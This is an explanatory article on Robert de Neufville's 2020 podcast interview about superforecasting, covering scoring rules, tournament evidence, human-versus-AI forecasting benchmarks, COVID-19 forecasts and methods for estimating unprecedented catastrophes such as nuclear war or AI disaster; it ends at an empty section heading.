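# Robert de Neufville on forecasting catastrophe: the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview

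## The interview and the forecasting record behind it

*On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* is a roughly 80-minute podcast episode on how people assign probabilities to future events and how far to trust those probabilities when the event is a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it on 30 April 2020. Much of the conversation between de Neufville and the host, Lucas Perry, is about the COVID-19 pandemic, which was then a few months old.

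De Neufville is a political scientist with degrees from Harvard and Berkeley. He finished in the top 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, which made him a superforecaster. The term covers people who ranked at about that level for accuracy in the tournament, and people with comparable records whom the company Good Judgment, a spin-off from the winning team, later recruited. He doesn't love the word, and compares it to a basketball professional claiming to play "super basketball". In 2020 he still forecast for Good Judgment as a side gig, and he also worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm to human civilisation worldwide. Existential risk is narrower, covering human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

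The interview's argument comes from the difference between those two jobs. Short-range forecasting is a skill that varies between people, seems to improve with practice, and can be measured with a scoring rule. The evidence covers political, social and economic questions up to about two years ahead. De Neufville expects the same techniques to help with longer-range questions, but nobody has run the long experiment needed to test this. His main technique, asking how often similar things have happened before, is also of little help with unprecedented events such as a catastrophe caused by AI. A tournament record is therefore least useful as evidence of skill in forecasting the risks that matter most to the research institute.

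### How a forecast gets a score

A tournament question asks whether an event will happen by a certain date. Its author fixes the date and the criteria in advance, and settling the question as yes or no under them is called resolution. De Neufville usually starts from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past situations. If it has happened seven times in the last fifty years, the starting estimate is 14% a year. The comparable situations are called the reference class, and choosing them takes judgement. For an election, the reference class might be every race with an incumbent, or only those in a weak economy, and the two can give quite different base rates. For rare events, he suggests decomposition, which means splitting the event into the steps it requires, estimating each step and combining the estimates.

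The usual score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

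De Neufville describes accuracy mostly in terms of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 15% chance, about 15% of them happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of a set of questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but earns a Brier score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

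Perry is interested in probabilities because they make it possible to compare risks by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 2% chance of losing a million lives means an expected loss of 20,000 lives. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss halves, and the case for spending money on prevention may be half as strong.

### The IARPA tournament

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its forecasting tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). Five research programmes competed, each free to recruit, train and combine its forecasters as it liked. The intelligence community chose the questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and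 Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock, a psychologist, had spent years scoring political experts' predictions and had found the experts overconfident.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the tournament's first two years. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they wished during that time. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests, which supports de Neufville's complaint that press stories about ordinary people beating the professionals were a little overblown.

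The project also randomly assigned its forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and covered reference classes, averaging several estimates and common biases. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy in both years. The first superforecasters were the 60 best performers from the first year, five from each of twelve experimental conditions, whom the project then put in five elite teams of twelve.

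Mellers and colleagues add the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so their scale runs from 0 to 2. Halved to fit the formula above, their second-year averages look like this:

| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

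Superforecasters did about as well in the first week a question was open as untrained individuals did in the last week. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so raw averages are a rough guide, but the superforecasters' lead remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters held their accuracy two years in a row. If their first-year results had been luck, their accuracy would have fallen in the second. It is less clear how much of their lead came from talent, because they also made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and had one another to argue with. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) left open how well others would have done with the same label and the same kind of teammates. De Neufville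 thinks intelligence is among the strongest predictors of forecasting ability but isn't enough alone. That fits *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which lists cognitive ability alongside political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, time spent deliberating and frequent updating.

A large share of the project's winning margin came from the algorithm that combined its forecasts. The project's best method beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other research programmes by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruits, training and collaborative working with roughly 10% each, and the algorithm with a further 35%. The algorithm included extremising, which means pushing a group's average forecast further from 50% to correct for information lost in averaging. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence for an event and each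 says 70%, their pooled evidence probably justifies more than 70%.

The method could still fail badly. One question in 2011 asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 0.72 on that question (on the 0-to-1 scale), worse than untrained people working alone. One bad score is weak evidence of whether 20% was a poor estimate, and this problem is much more serious when forecasting catastrophes.

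### Three claims about who beat whom

De Neufville told Perry that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before a question resolved than others were at 100 days. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the same finding for all four years of the tournament and specifies that the "others" were regular forecasters in the tournament, not experts or analysts. De Neufville's claim is correct for that comparison. AI Impacts sensibly cautions that the ratio might not hold for other kinds of questions, since information about the weather is useful for days while information about the climate is useful for decades. In the first two years, the average question was open for 102 days and the longest for 418, so forecasts from 300 days out can only have come from a minority of questions.

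The claim that superforecasters "decisively" beat subject matter experts is much weaker. Neither of the two 2014 papers compares them with experts. The claim is usually supported by Tetlock's earlier study, in which 284 experts struggled to outperform simple statistical models, but that study included no superforecasters and no contest to motivate participants to do their best. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) looked for direct comparisons and found surprisingly few. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The only study that compared a pooled crowd of forecasters with a pooled crowd of experts was unpublished, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* likewise puts top forecasters only slightly ahead of experts.

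Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied to Leech and Yagudin that most of the research they cited did not include superforecasters, and that forecasters and experts get the best results by working together. The first point is fair, but it removes support from both the original claim and the criticism. The second is close to what de Neufville says later in the interview, where he admits that he depends completely on experts for his facts. He complains that experts turn good knowledge into bad probabilities, and his evidence is a survey of COVID-19 specialists, some of whom may have spent only ten minutes on it.

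The third claim, the famous one, is that superforecasters using little more than Google beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. David Ignatius made it public in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column, which gave a figure of 30% and apparently drew on a leak. People later cited a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues that compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the intelligence community. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On 139 questions, the project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23, a margin of about 35%.

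Leech and Yagudin object that the two sides pooled their forecasts differently. The project's winning figure came from an algorithm that selected forecasters, weighted them by past accuracy and other traits, and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts were pooled only through a thinly traded prediction market. When Goldstein and colleagues compared the analysts' market with a market of the project's forecasters, the two were about equally accurate. A simple average of the forecasters' predictions did notably worse than the analysts. The researchers had also picked the best algorithm after seeing the results, though they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

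In the comments under the review, Tim Oliver pointed out that the winning pool contained thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin at first defended the usual description, which the project's own researchers had used in print. He then asked Good Judgment, which confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a paper on forecasting for government, argued that the market was also a poor test of expertise. He said outsiders don't know whether analysts traded on their own subjects or treated the market as a game, and that people tend to overrate secret information because it is secret.

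De Neufville's claim holds in a narrower but still useful form. A well-designed system for collecting and combining volunteers' judgements beat the system the intelligence community was using. It is unknown whether analysts would have closed the gap with the same algorithm. Leech and Yagudin suspect they would have closed some of it, and the even result between the two markets makes that plausible.

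### The AI comparison since 2020

De Neufville also said that people had tried to bring AI into forecasting and that superforecasters were still, as far as he knew, "the gold standard". That remained true for at least four years. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test of 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, so the answers cannot be in any system's training data. Expert forecasters beat the best large language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) on a random subset of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later measured the remaining gap at 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress, and projected parity for November 2026.

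Parity came early. In July 2026 the institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi, the leader, was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Those questions more often concern one-off events, while the benchmark's other half comes from data series such as share prices, where it helps that a machine can look up a lot of data.

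The weak point is the human side of the comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and today's systems are tested on entirely different questions. The institute compares the two by adjusting statistically for difficulty, but warns that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this problem and adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though teamwork and updating account for much of superforecasters' accuracy. The company also thinks the questions are too easy to answer from databases (one asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record), and suspects that some systems largely copy the market prices they are given. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

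Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake here, but the objection about the baseline is sound. The copying charge proves less than it seems to. *The Copier Line* tested the benchmark's entrants against the market prices supplied with the questions and found that none clearly beat them, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median both came close. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* noted that the baseline also favors the humans in one respect, because it compares a single AI entry with the median of a crowd, which is normally more accurate than most of the crowd's members.

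Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by hiring people afresh. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, get three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The ten best bots answer the same questions without seeing the humans' forecasts. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened divided by the professionals', so zero is a tie and a negative number means that the humans won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series so far:

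| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant human lead |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26 the shortfall is about a quarter of one percent. Individual professionals still do well, though only four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus's earlier statement that its professionals led "by a large margin", but the 2026 seasons no longer support that. These professionals forecast live and could confer, so two of the objections to ForecastBench don't apply. However, the contest scores each forecast only once, when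 the question closes, so it doesn't test the value of patient updating.

De Neufville has also changed his mind, writing in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in August 2026 he thought AI forecasters were close to human performance, which he hadn't thought a year earlier. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in AI forecasters doing well, the opposite of Good Judgment's interest. Alexander goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), arguing that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

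The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would compare them with AI systems directly instead of by extrapolation. The results do not appear to be out as of early December. On present evidence, "the gold standard" is out of date for short, well-defined questions, where the best AI systems are at least level with very good humans or too close to separate. Alexander's next concern is how quickly that success declines on other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chances of another. De Neufville raised much the same doubt in 2020 about human forecasts of anything more than two years away.

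## Making a short-range forecast and keeping score

De Neufville's answers to Perry in the Future of Life Institute interview imply an order of steps for forecasting questions that resolve within a year or two.

1. Fix a question that will resolve. Besides a date and criteria, it needs an answer worth knowing, and de Neufville calls writing such questions a skill of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* has a good example of the difficulty. In April 2020 its author made a prediction about whether the San Francisco Bay Area would "stay locked down" beyond 15 June. He later judged that it had, because nobody could eat in a restaurant, but admitted that others might object, since some restaurants were open for take-out.
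2. Choose a reference class and take its base rate. The 14% a year from seven events in 50 years becomes about 7% for a question that runs six months. The annual figure is rougher than it looks, because seven events would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 7% to 26%.
3. Extend a clear trend. De Neufville once had to forecast mortality by age group in English districts, about which he knew nothing, and mostly projected past data. The trend must have the right shape, though. If cases double every three days, they multiply by five in a week. Someone who extends the last three days' average rise in a straight line will expect them only to double, and will be 57% too low.
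4. Adjust for the specifics of the case. De Neufville warns against detailed scenarios here, since every added detail makes a story less likely to come true.
5. Write down a number before looking at anyone else's. De Neufville does this to avoid anchoring, the pull of the first figure a person sees.
6. Compare, discuss and revise. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, found that merely seeing the spread of other people's forecasts improved accuracy, though less than working in a team did. They didn't test whether it helps to commit to a number first.
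7. Take the group's median, giving recent forecasts more weight, and extremise it.

The fourth step can go wrong even with good sources. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) describes a question about when German football clubs would next admit the public. The superforecasters favoured the right answer from early July 2020. In mid-August Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out the return of fans, so the forecasters moved away from that answer. The clubs admitted limited crowds in September anyway.

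De Neufville couldn't explain how to teach someone to choose a reference class, which he calls "a big part of the trick". He can argue for one set of past cases over another, but he ultimately relies on a feel for what is relevant. He also relies on feel to judge what a 1% or 2% chance means. He thinks of 2% as one time in 50, and compares the skill to a jump shot, which you learn by practicing and finding out when you were wrong. He thinks superforecasters can often tell 50% from 52%. If so, the precision comes from the later steps, because a base rate built on seven events isn't that precise.

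### Extremising

If *p* is the group's forecast and *a* is the strength of the push, the extremised forecast is:

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With *a* = 1, the forecast stays the same. With *a* = 2, a forecast of 80% becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a description of the practice that gives a similar figure, 85%. Ungar and colleagues used values between 3 and 4, which turn 80% into 98% or more. Good Judgment keeps its current settings private, and de Neufville didn't know them.

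*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes two effects that pull combined forecasts towards 50%, which extremising corrects. The first arises because probabilities are bounded. A person who should say 95% can err upwards by only five points but downwards by many more, so errors drag the average towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median, which is roughly what Good Judgment uses. The second effect arises because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. It distorts the median too, so it is the one that matters for de Neufville's platform.

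The push can also do harm. Ungar and colleagues note that if every forecaster gives the same number, it may be best not to adjust it. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for one way of averaging, a slight push is more likely to help than hurt.

For rare events, the formula may push forecasts the wrong way. It moves them away from 50%, so at *a* = 2 a forecast of 2% shrinks to 0.04%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues that forecasts should be pushed away from the base rate instead. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is nearer to 50%. If a disaster has a base rate of 1% and the group says 2%, the forecasters have found a reason for extra worry, and extremising should raise their number. *Skew-Adjusted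 Extremized-Mean*, by Powell, Satopää and colleagues, gives a simple formula of this kind, which doubles the distance from the base rate when the strength is 2. It turns the 2% into 3%, about seventy times the usual formula's answer.

### The 97% forecast

De Neufville's worst score came from the 2016 US presidential election. The night before, he gave Hillary Clinton a 97% chance of winning. That forecast scores 0.97² = 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible. He calls it a bad forecast in hindsight, but defends it by noting that it was the only one of his thirty-some forecasts at 97% to fail.

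Suppose there were 31 independent forecasts. If each event really had a 97% chance, the probability of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.97³¹, or 61%, so a single miss is unremarkable. But a forecaster whose "97%" events happen only 90% of the time would still have a 17% chance of at most one miss in 31. Exactly one miss is a little under three times as likely for the well-calibrated forecaster as for the overconfident one. The defence is fair, but 31 forecasts are too few to show that events given a 97% chance happen 97% of the time.

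His reasoning is easier to criticise than his record. De Neufville credits Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, for giving Donald Trump a better chance because the polls might be wrong in the same direction in several states at once. A candidate might have an 80% chance in each of three states and lose the election only by losing all three. The chance of defeat is then 0.2³, less than 1%, if the polling errors are independent, but 20% if they always go together. Anyone could have checked the assumption of independence before the vote, without waiting for thirty more elections.

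### Why rare events defeat the score

If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for an inaccurate forecast. When the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 2% adds an average penalty of only 0.01² = 0.0001 points per question, even though it doubles the estimate of the expected loss. A forecast of 0% adds the same penalty, though it is much worse advice about a catastrophe.

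A track record would also take a long time to show whether 1% or 2% was the better forecast. Telling them apart takes roughly 800 independent questions, by the usual statistical standard of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Over that many questions, about 8 events should happen if the true chance is 1%, and about 16 if it is 2%. A forecaster with one such question a year would need about 800 years. A logarithmic score like Metaculus's penalizes a 0% forecast without limit if the event happens, but it can't make up for the lack of data.

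The platform de Neufville used accepted only whole percentages, and he rounded anything below half a percent down to zero, so a risk of 1 in 250 got the same forecast as a risk of 1 in a million. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the first risk means 4,000 expected deaths and the second means one.

Averaging scores over the days a question is open can create another distortion. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* considers an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. An honest forecaster, who says 60% and then 0%, can expect a score of 0.168. One who says 75% and then 0% can expect 0.15, which is better. If the event doesn't happen, perfect scores in the second half reduce the average penalty for exaggerating. If it does happen, the question closes before the second half, so the higher forecast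 gets its full advantage. Under the same assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score for a 1% event is almost 2%.

### Learning from one surprise

De Neufville told Perry that you can infer "almost nothing from an n of 1", meaning a single case, though he allowed that a "1%" event that happens is some reason for suspicion. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much. Suppose you are 90% sure that a forecaster is reliable, so that events given 1% happen 1% of the time. The alternative is that the forecaster is careless and such events happen 10% of the time. Then one of them happens:

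P(reliable | event) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 47%

One surprise has cut your confidence from 90% to 47%. If the event had not happened, your confidence would have risen only to 91%, and it would take about 24 questions without a surprise to make up for this one. So you can learn a good deal about gross errors from a single case, but much less about small ones. If you suspect that the forecaster's "1%" events really happen 2% of the time, the same surprise lowers your confidence only from 90% to 82%. These results also depend on how much you trusted the forecaster to begin with, which you can't learn from a single case.

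People make the opposite mistake when they give too much credit to lucky guesses. De Neufville's example is someone who announced in November 2019 that a pandemic was definitely coming. Many people would call that person a prophet, but de Neufville thinks the forecast was poor because nobody he knew of had good enough evidence at the time.

### The experts' COVID-19 forecasts

De Neufville said the COVID-19 experts whose forecasts he read on FiveThirtyEight underestimated exponential growth. He also complained that they gave chances of 5% or 10% to practically impossible outcomes, such as positive US tests falling from about 25,000 a day to 2,000 within a week.

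The forecasts came from weekly surveys of infectious disease modellers. McAndrew and Reich (2020), in *COVID19 expert survey*, list thirteen rounds between February and May, seven of which FiveThirtyEight covered. On 16 and 17 March the experts estimated how many US cases the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would report by 29 March. According to the blog Power Line, their consensus was about 20,000, with an 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500. Hot Air (2020), a conservative news site, reported that the true figure was about six times the consensus. Some readers suspected that FiveThirtyEight had printed the wrong target date, though one of its staff apparently stood by the date. In the survey a week later, the experts expected 117,000 cases by 29 March, and the actual number was 139,000.

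The fuller record supports the complaint about growth only for the first weeks. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, pooled the forecasts of about 19 experts a week. In the first four surveys, the pool's middle estimate of cases at the end of the week was 51% too low on average, about the error that comes from projecting a straight line when cases are doubling every three days. In the other nine, it was 2.5% too high on average, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that average. So the experts had largely corrected the underestimate by the time of the interview. They had been getting weekly feedback on their forecasts since 9 March, and daily cases were no longer rising as steeply.

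Increased testing, as well as misjudging exponential growth, may have caused the early misses. Hot Air pointed out that the United States went from 10,000–15,000 tests a day to 100,000 in under two weeks, and more testing finds more cases. But ordinary people did misjudge the curve. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the case counts for the five days that had just passed. Their answers rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7% on average.

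De Neufville said a computer fitting an exponential curve would have had no problem. That is plausible for a week, but over a month, doubling every three days would have turned 139,000 US cases into 142 million. The models researchers ran had mixed results against people. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three comparisons, one on flu and two on COVID-19, in which humans tended to beat the models at predicting cases, though the models did better at predicting deaths in the two COVID-19 studies.

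The second complaint, that the experts wasted probability on impossible outcomes, has some support. All thirteen of the pool's 90% ranges contained the true number of cases, which McAndrew and Reich took as a sign that the ranges were too wide. This is weak evidence, because thirteen perfectly judged ranges would all contain the true number about a quarter of the time. From 13 April the surveys also asked experts to divide their probability among ranges of case numbers, a format that may tempt busy people to put a few percent in every range.

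Individual experts could be far too confident. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts in April 2020. The median expert expected 30,000 UK deaths by the end of the year, and the official count was 75,346. Only 36% of the experts gave a "75% sure" range that included it. Members of the public did worse. Their median forecast was 20,000, and only 10% gave a range that included the official count. Pooling narrow ranges that disagree produces a wide one, so a group's range can be too wide even when its members' ranges are too narrow.

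The American experts' long-range forecast was better than de Neufville's criticism might suggest. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 US deaths had been reported, their pooled forecast gave about a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year. The count reached 336,802. In late March, a model used by the federal government predicted 81,000.

### De Neufville's own expectations

De Neufville also told Perry what he expected over the next year, cautioning that he was no virologist. He found it "really hard to imagine a vaccine in the near future", although he had heard that one might be possible by November. US regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020. He thought there was a "good chance" that social distancing would last well into 2021, and it did. US health authorities advised even vaccinated people to keep their distance until May of that year. He was also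 right that the virus might remain a danger for years and that a vaccine's protection might fade.

He dismissed a quick V-shaped economic recovery as a fantasy, but said unemployment might fall faster than in earlier recessions. That hedge was right, as US unemployment fell from almost 15% in April 2020 to under 7% by the end of the year. He was, however, too pessimistic about output, which had passed its pre-pandemic level by mid-2021.

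None of these forecasts can count toward his track record, because he gave no probabilities. The distancing forecast would score 0.20 if "good chance" meant 55% and 0.01 if it meant 90%. Leaving out probabilities is forgivable in a conversation rather than a tournament, but his own first step would have ruled these forecasts out.

Good Judgment's superforecasters did put numbers on similar questions. It isn't known whether de Neufville contributed to them. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say* (2020) gave one forecast from 4 February and several from 25 May:

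| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 cases worldwide by 20 March 2020 | 77% | Yes (266,000) | 0.05 |
| US drug regulator approves a COVID-19 treatment before July 2021 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Vaccine doses for 25 million people distributed in the US by 31 March 2021 | 9% | Yes, counting emergency authorisation as approval | 0.83 |
| US output lower in the second quarter of 2021 than two years earlier | 99% | No | 0.98 |

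The output forecast did worse than de Neufville's on Clinton. Others were cautious about vaccines too. A Center for Global Development model based on expert interviews gave a 50% chance of an approved vaccine by the end of April 2021.

Good Judgment's forecasts score much better in its own review, which covers nine questions about reopening schools, sport and travel and gives an average of about 0.05 on the scale used here. But more than 40 of the company's COVID-19 questions had resolved by August 2021, and the vaccine and output questions are not among the nine. The magazine's selection isn't a fair sample either. It shows forecasts from single days, while the company's scores average over the life of each question and so reward forecasters for updating. The two bad misses are also related, because early vaccines helped the economy recover, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting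 than two independent failures would be.

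## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe without precedent

Pandemics suit de Neufville's method better than most catastrophes because there have been several. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he named the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 1957 and the coronavirus pandemic of 2020. Three in 103 years is a base rate of 2.9% a year, not far from the 2% he mentioned elsewhere, though he said he was making that figure up. At 2.9% a year, someone who lives to 75 has an 89% chance of seeing at least one, which fits his remark that something like this happens in just about everyone's lifetime.

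The estimated rate depends on which pandemics are counted and when the count starts. Adding the 1968 influenza pandemic raises it to 3.9%, and adding the much milder 2009 swine flu as well raises it to 4.9%. Starting in 1918, a pandemic year, also inflates the rate. From 1919, his list has two pandemics in 102 years, or 2.0%. Even if everyone agreed on the list and the dates, three pandemics in 103 years would be consistent with a true annual rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

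De Neufville warned that 1918 is very different from 2020, so the background risk may have changed. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, report arguments in both directions. Global travel, crowded megacities and factory farms may have made pandemics more likely than the record implies, while laboratories have generally become safer. If the annual risk doubled in 1969, halfway through the period, three pandemics would imply a risk of about 1.9% a year before the change and 3.9% since. But the record can't show whether the risk changed. De Neufville's list has two pandemics in the first half of the period and only one in the second, so a forecaster who raises the estimate is relying on what they know about factory farms and global travel.

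### When there is no base rate

Nuclear war has a single precedent. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that one nuclear war in 72 years suggests a rate of 1.4% a year, but explain why this figure should not be used. The United States invented the bomb during the Second World War, when it had no nuclear-armed enemy, and those conditions cannot recur. The danger also rises and falls with international tension, and several near misses suggest that the true rate is higher. In addition, a large enough nuclear war might have left nobody alive to estimate the rate.

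An AI catastrophe has no precedent at all. Statisticians do have a formula for events that haven't happened yet, the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* years without the event, the chance of it in the next year is:

1 / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every annual probability from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. If you start counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, there have been 70 years without a catastrophe, and the chance of one in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If you start in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the current boom, the chance is 1/16, or 6%. If you start today, it is 50%. The answer depends on the starting date, which is arbitrary. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 51% counting from 1956 and 83% counting from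 2012.

De Neufville didn't use this rule, which is flawed here because a year without the event is evidence of safety only if the event could have happened that year. In January 2025, he pointed out in Policy Prompt's *How to Predict the Future with Accuracy* that nobody could have used a nuclear weapon before its invention, or built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) a hundred years ago. Most of the years since 1956 therefore provide almost no evidence about advanced AI, and the same may be true of most years since 2012.

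The rule can also lead people who know little about a risk to overestimate it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

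### Breaking the event into steps

In place of a base rate, de Neufville suggested decomposition, such as asking which systems would have to fail for a nuclear war to start, or what steps would lead to an AI catastrophe. He said he might be able to estimate some of the steps better than the whole. Goodwin and Wright make a good case for this in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*. Many of the steps towards a rare disaster are fairly common and have base rates of their own. Decomposition also spares people from having to distinguish a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, which they struggle to do.

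If a catastrophe requires four steps, its probability is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each probability after the first is the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |

If one person says 70% at each of four steps and another says 30%, each is only 20 points from 50%, but their final estimates differ by a factor of about thirty. Splitting the same story into more steps also makes it look less likely. Someone with no idea who says 50% every time will get 6% from four steps but 1.6% from six.

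The extremes in the table may exaggerate the uncertainty because, as Beard and colleagues warn, several extreme values rarely occur together. If each step is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%, and the four are independent, all four will be 30% only one time in 81. But a person's general attitude to AI probably affects every answer, which would make the extremes much more likely. If the four steps always share the same value, the average of the three results is 10%, well above the 6% from using 50% for every step.

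The events themselves can also be related. In 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages. A candidate who has survived the first three is probably stronger than expected. If his chance at each of the last three then rises to 80%, his overall chance is 6.4%, about four times the unrounded figure of 1.6%. Silver avoided much the same mistake with the state polls a year later.

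For AI, the remedy is to estimate the chance that each safeguard fails, assuming the previous ones already have. If a company has released a dangerous system despite warnings, its regulators may well be weak too.

A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster. If there are three unrelated routes, each with four steps at 50%, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is about 18%, nearly three times the chance for a single chain. An estimate will be too low if it leaves out routes or ignores how one failure makes the next more likely. Vivid stories can make it too high. De Neufville told Policy Prompt that he is a little wary of scenarios, because people who hear one described tend to overrate its chances.

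People can agree on the steps that would lead to a catastrophe and still reach very different estimates of its probability. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on more dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same steps, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and biosecurity then fails to contain it, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

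### The institute's models

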